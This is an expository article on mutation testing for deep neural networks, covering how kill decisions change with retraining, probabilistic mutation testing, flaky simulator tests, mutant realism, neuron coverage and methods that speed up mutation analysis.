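A mutation score may change when a tester repeats the experiment with newly trained networks, even if the faults, test set and kill rule stay the same. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol, 2022) measured how often this happens with DeepCrime's statistical kill rule, which compares 20 trainings of the original network with 20 of the mutant.

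### Kill decisions that change with retraining

They used a network that classifies handwritten digits and a fault that removes part of its training data. They trained 200 networks without the fault (the originals) and 200 with it at each of five severities (the mutants). Then they repeatedly drew 20 originals and 20 mutants at random and applied the rule. As a control, they split the 200 originals into two halves and treated one half as mutants.

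| Training data removed | Draws in which the rule killed the mutant | Result with the networks DeepCrime published |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | n/a |
| 3% | 13% | Survived |
| 9% | 45% | Killed |
| 12% | 47% | Survived |
| 19% | 85% | Killed |
| 31% | 100% | Killed |

With 9% of the data removed, two testers who each train their own 40 networks will disagree about half the time on whether the mutant is killed. On DeepCrime's published networks, the rule killed the mutant that had lost 9% of the data and missed the one that had lost 12%. One such reversal can send DeepCrime's binary search for the weakest detectable fault into the wrong half of the range.

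The 6% in the control is close to what a 5% significance level should produce. DeepCrime's minimum effect size of 0.5 does not lower this rate, because with 20 trainings on each side, a difference is significant in an ordinary t-test only if Cohen's d is at least about 0.64.

Training more networks would make most decisions more stable. But if a mutant's true effect size is exactly 0.5, the measured value will fall below 0.5 about half the time, however many networks the tester trains.

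### A probability instead of a verdict

Tambon and colleagues therefore estimate how likely the rule is to kill a mutant. Their method, probabilistic mutation testing, has five steps:

1. Train a pool of 200 originals and 200 mutants.
2. Draw 20 networks from each pool, apply DeepCrime's rule, and repeat this $N = 100$ times. Let $k$ be the number of kills.
3. Calculate a probability distribution for the kill rate. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, the result is the beta distribution $\text{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+N-k)$.
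4. Resample the two pools 100 times, repeat steps 2 and 3 for each, and average the 100 distributions. This shows how much the result depends on which networks happen to be in the pools.
5. Compare the average with two ideal cases, one in which the rule never kills the mutant and one in which it always does.

If the rule kills a mutant in 80 of 100 draws, the mean of the distribution in step 3 is 81/102, or 0.79, and its 95% interval is about 0.16 wide. For the mutant with 19% of the data removed, the averaged distribution had a mean of 0.8 and an interval 0.4 wide. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from the choice of trained networks, even with 200 in each pool.

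The comparison in step 5 uses the Hellinger distance $H$, as one of RLMutation's kill rules does:

$$R = \frac{H(\text{mutant}, \text{never killed})}{H(\text{mutant}, \text{always killed})}$$

A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither case. When Tambon and colleagues compared originals with other originals, the ratios were at most about 0.82, and they used this result to set their scale. They suggest a cautious tester should accept a kill only if $R$ is at least 1.15.

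The five mutants of the digit classifier had ratios of 0.91, 1.00, 1.00, 1.05 and more than 2, in order of severity. Only the last counts as killed at a threshold of 1.15, whereas three counted as killed with DeepCrime's networks. The paper gives complete results for 18 mutants of the digit classifier and a film recommender. Of these, 12 count as killed under DeepCrime's rule and 6 under the stricter threshold.

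However, the ratio is a poor summary of the probability. A mutant that the rule kills in 85% of draws scores only 1.05, barely more than a mutant it kills in 45%, because the Hellinger distance is close to 1 whenever two distributions hardly overlap, and a kill rate of 85% is already far from both ideal cases. An engineer would learn more from the kill rate and its interval.

The method also needs ten times as many training runs as DeepCrime. Tambon and colleagues found that the sampling error was relatively small with 190 networks, and largest for faults of medium severity. They tested the digit classifier, the film recommender and a network that estimates where a person is looking, but no network that controls a machine. In reinforcement learning, muPRL's bootstrap check found 88% agreement, which suggests similar instability.

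### Stable mutants without retraining

Changing the weights of an already trained network avoids most of this training, but it introduces randomness of its own. *MuFF* reduces this randomness by applying each mutation operator to several trained originals. It generates mutants until their average accuracy is stable, with a small standard error.

Stable mutants can still be too easy to kill, so *MuFF* adds two operators that weaken individual weights or neurons. A binary search then finds settings at which tests can kill the mutants, but not easily. On average, the resulting scores were 60 percentage points more sensitive to test set quality than those of DeepMutation++, and 25 points more sensitive than those of DeepCrime. *MuFF* generated mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime.

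These gains make experiments easier to repeat, but a mutation score can be very sensitive to a weak test set even if the mutants don't resemble real faults.

### Simulators that don't repeat

The same network can pass a simulated driving test on one run and fail it on the next. Testers call such a test flaky. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that the paths of vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA varied significantly between runs with identical starting conditions. Collisions and heavy computer load were major contributors.

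Estimates of how common flaky tests are differ widely. Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports a rate of between 1% and 5%, depending on the definition of a failed test.

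Robots have the same problem. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a small rover whose neural controller takes varying time to compute each command. Communication delays, image processing and the physics engine add further variation.

Even a few flaky tests can ruin a kill decision based on single runs. Suppose a mutant behaves exactly like the original, and a flaky test fails with probability $f$ on either of them. The test appears to kill the mutant if the original passes and the mutant fails, which has probability $f(1-f)$. If a suite has $m$ such tests, the chance of at least one false kill is

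$$1 - \big(1 - f(1-f)\big)^m$$

For a suite of 100 tests, this gives:

| Flaky tests | False kill if each fails half the time | False kill if each fails a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 9% |
| 5 | 76% | 38% |
| 33 | over 99.9% | 96% |

Flakiness can also hide a real fault, because the mutant may pass by luck, or the original may fail and disqualify the test.

Discarding flaky tests can remove useful ones, because some are flaky only because their results are close to the limit. If the toy car stops between 1.95 and 2.10 m from the van, depending on the run, the test is flaky under the 2 m rule, but it is also one of the best tests for a mutant that brakes slightly late. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) runs each test in more than one simulator and gives priority to tests with the same outcome in each. This may also favour tests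 with results far from the limit, where small differences between simulators are less likely to change the outcome.

Testers can keep borderline tests by running them repeatedly. If the original passes all ten runs, the mutant has to fail at least five out of ten for Fisher's exact test to find a significant difference. The tester also has to allow for the number of tests in the suite, since each one adds a chance of a false kill. Shin suggests treating two runs as equivalent if their difference stays below a threshold, and using confidence intervals from repeated simulations.

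The number of simulations rises quickly if the networks vary too. Running 100 tests ten times on each of a mutant's 20 trained networks takes 20,000 simulations, or about two weeks at one minute each. Running every test only once on each network reduces this to 2,000. The spread of the results then includes both the differences between networks and the randomness of the simulator. This design can't separate the two sources of variation, but deciding whether the mutant is killed doesn't require separating them. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) makes the general point that repeated runs in CARLA leave time for only a small fraction of the possible tests.

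### Measuring resemblance to real faults

A repeatable mutation score may still be based on unrealistic faults. Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, compared mutants with 86 real faults from four public collections. All the faulty programs performed classification, and none controlled a physical system. The researchers generated the mutants with DeepCrime's operators, which act before training, and trained every original program, faulty program and mutant five times.

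They say that a test input kills a faulty network if the corresponding original classifies it correctly and the faulty network doesn't. The killing probability $K(t)$ is the share of the five trainings in which this happens for input $t$. A mutant is realistic if the same inputs reveal it and the real fault $f$ about equally often:

$$\text{realism}_m = \frac{\sum_t \min\big(K_m(t),\, K_f(t)\big)}{\sum_t \max\big(K_m(t),\, K_f(t)\big)}$$

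Here are invented killing probabilities for four test images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mutant G | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mutant H | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

All three mutants have an average of 0.3, so a tester could not rank them by seriousness from the average alone. Their realism differs, though. Mutant G has a realism of 1.0/1.4, or 0.71, while mutant H has a realism of 0 because none of the images that reveal it reveal the real fault.

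The second measure, resistance, is high if few inputs kill the mutant and those inputs kill few other mutants:

$$\text{resistance}_m = (1 - S_m)\left(1 - \frac{\sum_t K_m(t)\, C_t}{\sum_t K_m(t)}\right)$$

$S_m$ is the mutant's average killing probability over all inputs, and $C_t$ is the average killing probability of input $t$ over all mutants. If G and H are the only mutants, their resistances are 0.49 and 0.42. H's resistance is lower because image 3, which accounts for most of H's kills, also kills G.

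On the three collections used to choose operators, median realism was low, typically between 0.15 and 0.30, although some mutants came close to 1. Using five trainings somewhat exaggerates the gap between mutants and real faults, because even two batches of networks with the same real fault would rarely match perfectly. Resistant mutants were no more likely to be realistic than other mutants. Between about 19% and 25% of mutants were above the median for both resistance and realism, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

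The measure compares only symptoms, and Ahmed and Makedonski acknowledge that a mutant can fail on the same inputs as a real fault for a completely different reason.

### Which operators the selection keeps

Ahmed and Makedonski grouped similar settings of each operator into 123 families, such as "remove 5% to 15% of the training data". They kept a family if at least a quarter of its mutants were above the median on both measures, which left 51. Of DeepCrime's 24 operators, 14 kept at least one family:

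- **Data:** wrong labels, missing data, unbalanced classes, noise and overlapping classes.
- **Training settings:** batch size, learning rate, loss function, optimiser and removal of the validation data.
- **Network:** activation function, dropout rate, initial weights and removal of a bias.

Five operators failed the criterion: changing the number of passes over the data, switching off batching, removing an activation function, adding one, and adding a penalty on large weights. The other five didn't apply to any of the programs.

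This selection may not suit a steering network. It drops shorter training, which was among the most reliably detectable faults in DeepCrime's experiment on such a network, and keeps the removal of validation data, which had no detectable effect there.

The researchers tested the selection on 24 faults they had not used to make it. The selection reduced the number of mutants by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194, and median resistance and realism hardly changed. The share of mutants above both medians rose from 22.1% to 26.6%.

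Stable medians are weak evidence for the method, because deleting mutants at random would also leave the medians roughly unchanged. The percentages imply that about 1,092 mutants were above both medians before the selection and 584 after it. A random sample of 2,194 mutants would have included about 485 of the 1,092. The selection therefore does better than chance, but it still discards almost half of the best mutants.

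*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, by the same group, found that mutants made before training are generally more realistic than those made afterwards. A tester therefore has to weigh *MuFF*'s speed against the likely loss of realism.

Panichella and Liem (2021) object to mutating training data at all. They compare training a network to writing a program until it passes a set of tests. On this view the training data are the tests, so corrupting them changes the test suite and not the product. Tambon and colleagues reply that the data determine what the network learns, which makes them part of its specification. For a car or robot, the practical question is whether a developer could have made the mistake that the mutation introduces, and developers do mislabel images.

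### The coupling effect in complete machines

No study seems to have tested the coupling effect on a complete driving system or robot. The closest experiments combined pairs of seeded faults in CartPole and LunarLander, but they didn't compare seeded faults with real ones.

A direct test of the coupling effect would need a collection of real faults that researchers can switch on and off. Shin notes that initial studies of bug fixes in driving systems exist, and calls for an open catalogue like Defects4J, which provides such a collection for Java programs. Researchers could then build many test suites of the same size and count the simple mutants and real faults each suite detects. The coupling effect would gain support if the suites that killed more mutants also found more real faults.

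Reproducing the faults would be a large part of the work. The four collections that Ahmed and Makedonski used list 221 faults, of which 86 met the inclusion criteria. Faults that appear only in a simulator whose outcomes vary would be even harder to reproduce.

### Neuron coverage

Mutation testing is expensive, so a cheaper measure that predicted fault detection equally well would be preferable. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. Here are invented activities for a steering network with four neurons and a threshold of 0.5:

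| Test image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Left bend | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Right bend | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The straight road covers one of the four neurons (25%). The left bend raises coverage to 50% and the right bend to 75%. Knowing that neuron 4 is uncovered is useful because these tests cannot detect any fault in its outgoing weights. If a tester silences neuron 4, all three steering angles stay the same and the mutant survives. An image taken at night might activate the neuron and give the tests a chance to kill the mutant.

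However, covering a neuron does not test it thoroughly. Suppose neuron 2 also reacts to the shadow of a bridge, making the car swerve left. An image of the bridge would reveal this dangerous fault but would not increase coverage, because the left bend already covers neuron 2. Coverage also does not measure whether the output is correct, so it would be 75% even if the network steered the wrong way on all three images. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would reduce coverage to 50% without any change to the network or the tests.

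Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, state that existing adequacy measures correlate only weakly with tests' ability to detect faults. They add that neuron coverage requires access to the model and its training data, which a tester may not have. Shin objects that neuron coverage concerns a single component and misses faults in how a car's modules interact. FalsifAI uses coverage criteria that include time to guide a search. Coverage has a more modest role here, because the search still checks every run against a property.

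### Adequacy measures for whole vehicles

Neelofar and Aleti propose Test suite Instance Space Adequacy (TISA), a set of measures that requires no access to the network. The measures describe how diverse a test suite is, how much of the space of possible tests it covers, and the range of bugs it has detected. A two-dimensional map of the tests shows which areas need more tests.

The researchers compared these measures with the number of bugs found when testing autonomous vehicles in simulation, and reported a very strong correlation and short computation times. This evidence is more directly relevant to vehicle safety than results from image classifiers, because the tests ran on the whole system. However, any measure that already includes detected bugs would correlate with the number of bugs partly because of how it is defined.

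A strong correlation may also reflect only the number of tests. In this invented example, larger suites cover more situations and find more bugs:

| Tests in the suite | Coverage | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 1 |
| 20 | 45% | 2 |
| 40 | 65% | 4 |
| 80 | 85% | 7 |

Across test suites of different sizes, the correlation between coverage and bugs found is 0.99, but this shows only that more tests find more bugs. If four suites of 40 tests each have coverage of 60%, 63%, 67% and 70% and find 4, 3, 3 and 4 bugs, the correlation among them is zero. An engineer who can run only 40 tests would then gain nothing by choosing the suite with the highest coverage.

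Diversity can have the same effect among suites of equal size. Forty tests spread across rain, night and heavy traffic are likely to activate more neurons, cover more of a map and find more bugs than 40 tests on the same sunny road. Counting the different kinds of conditions might therefore predict bugs as well as the coverage measure does. A fair comparison would keep the number of tests fixed and check whether adding the coverage measure to that count improves the prediction.

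Mutation scores need the same check, because adding tests to a suite never lowers the share of mutants that at least one test kills. A mutation score and a coverage measure will therefore usually agree across suites of different sizes, even if neither predicts real faults.

### What faster mutation testing saves

Computing time limits how often testers can repeat any of these experiments. Ahmed and Makedonski cite a DeepCrime analysis that took more than 123 hours for one small digit classifier. A DeepMutation experiment on three networks took about three weeks on a powerful server to run nearly 5,000 mutants on 10,000 inputs each.

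Their own selection leaves 55.6% fewer mutants to train, so the same budget allows about 45 trainings of each mutant instead of 20. This would make kill decisions more stable, but 45 is still far fewer than the 200 used in probabilistic mutation testing.

*On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (Lyons and Ghanbari, 2025) tests two ways to speed up mutation testing on eight small image classifiers. The first groups neurons with similar weights and mutates each group as a unit, which leaves fewer mutants to make and test. This reduced testing time by an average of 70% but overestimated the mutation score by 27%, so a true score of 0.60 would appear as about 0.76. Altering several neurons at once does more damage, which makes the mutants easier to kill.

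The second method mutates neurons individually and groups similar mutants. It tests one mutant from each group and assigns the result to the others. This saved 35% of the time with an average error of 2%, but that average is misleading because, as Lyons and Ghanbari note, positive and negative errors cancelled out. For example, two runs with errors of +10% and −8% would have an average error of 1%.

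Ghanbari and Tavakkol (2025), in *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing*, group mutants by their behaviour instead of their weights. Their tool, DM#, usually runs each mutant on just one input from each class. It treats the values of each output as a signal and uses a Fourier transform to calculate how strongly each frequency is present. If $F_1^{(i)}$ and $F_2^{(i)}$ are these strengths for output $i$ of two mutants, the similarity between the mutants is

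$$e^{-\delta}, \quad \delta = \max_i \big\| F_1^{(i)} - F_2^{(i)} \big\|$$

The maximum matters because a mutation often affects only some of the outputs. DM# then groups similar mutants and tests one from each group on the full test set. The table compares it with simpler methods on eight image classifiers and two text classifiers:

| Method | Average time saved | Average error in the score |
|---|---|---|
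| DM# | 28% | 0.7% |
| Random 75% of the mutants | 36% | 8.5% |
| Inputs near the boundary between classes | 67% | 10.9% |
| A few random inputs | 64% | 82.6% |

These errors are absolute values, so overestimates and underestimates can't cancel out. When Ghanbari and Tavakkol grouped the mutants by their raw outputs instead, the error was about 24 times as large. But on the image classifiers alone, random selection did nearly as well as DM#. It cut the time by 28% with an error of 3.2%, while DM# cut it by 25% with an error of 0.5%. A 3% error may be acceptable when retraining can change whether an individual mutant is killed.

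Both studies group mutants, which reduces the time needed to test them but not to create them. When faults are seeded before training, the tester still has to train every mutant, so the total saving would be smaller.

Neither study included a machine that moves, and grouping mutants by behaviour would be risky for such machines. DM# compares mutants on the same inputs, which for steering networks would have to be recorded images. Two networks with matching outputs on those images can still drive very differently. DM# might put both in one group, and if only the one that stays on the road were tested, the other would also be recorded as harmless.
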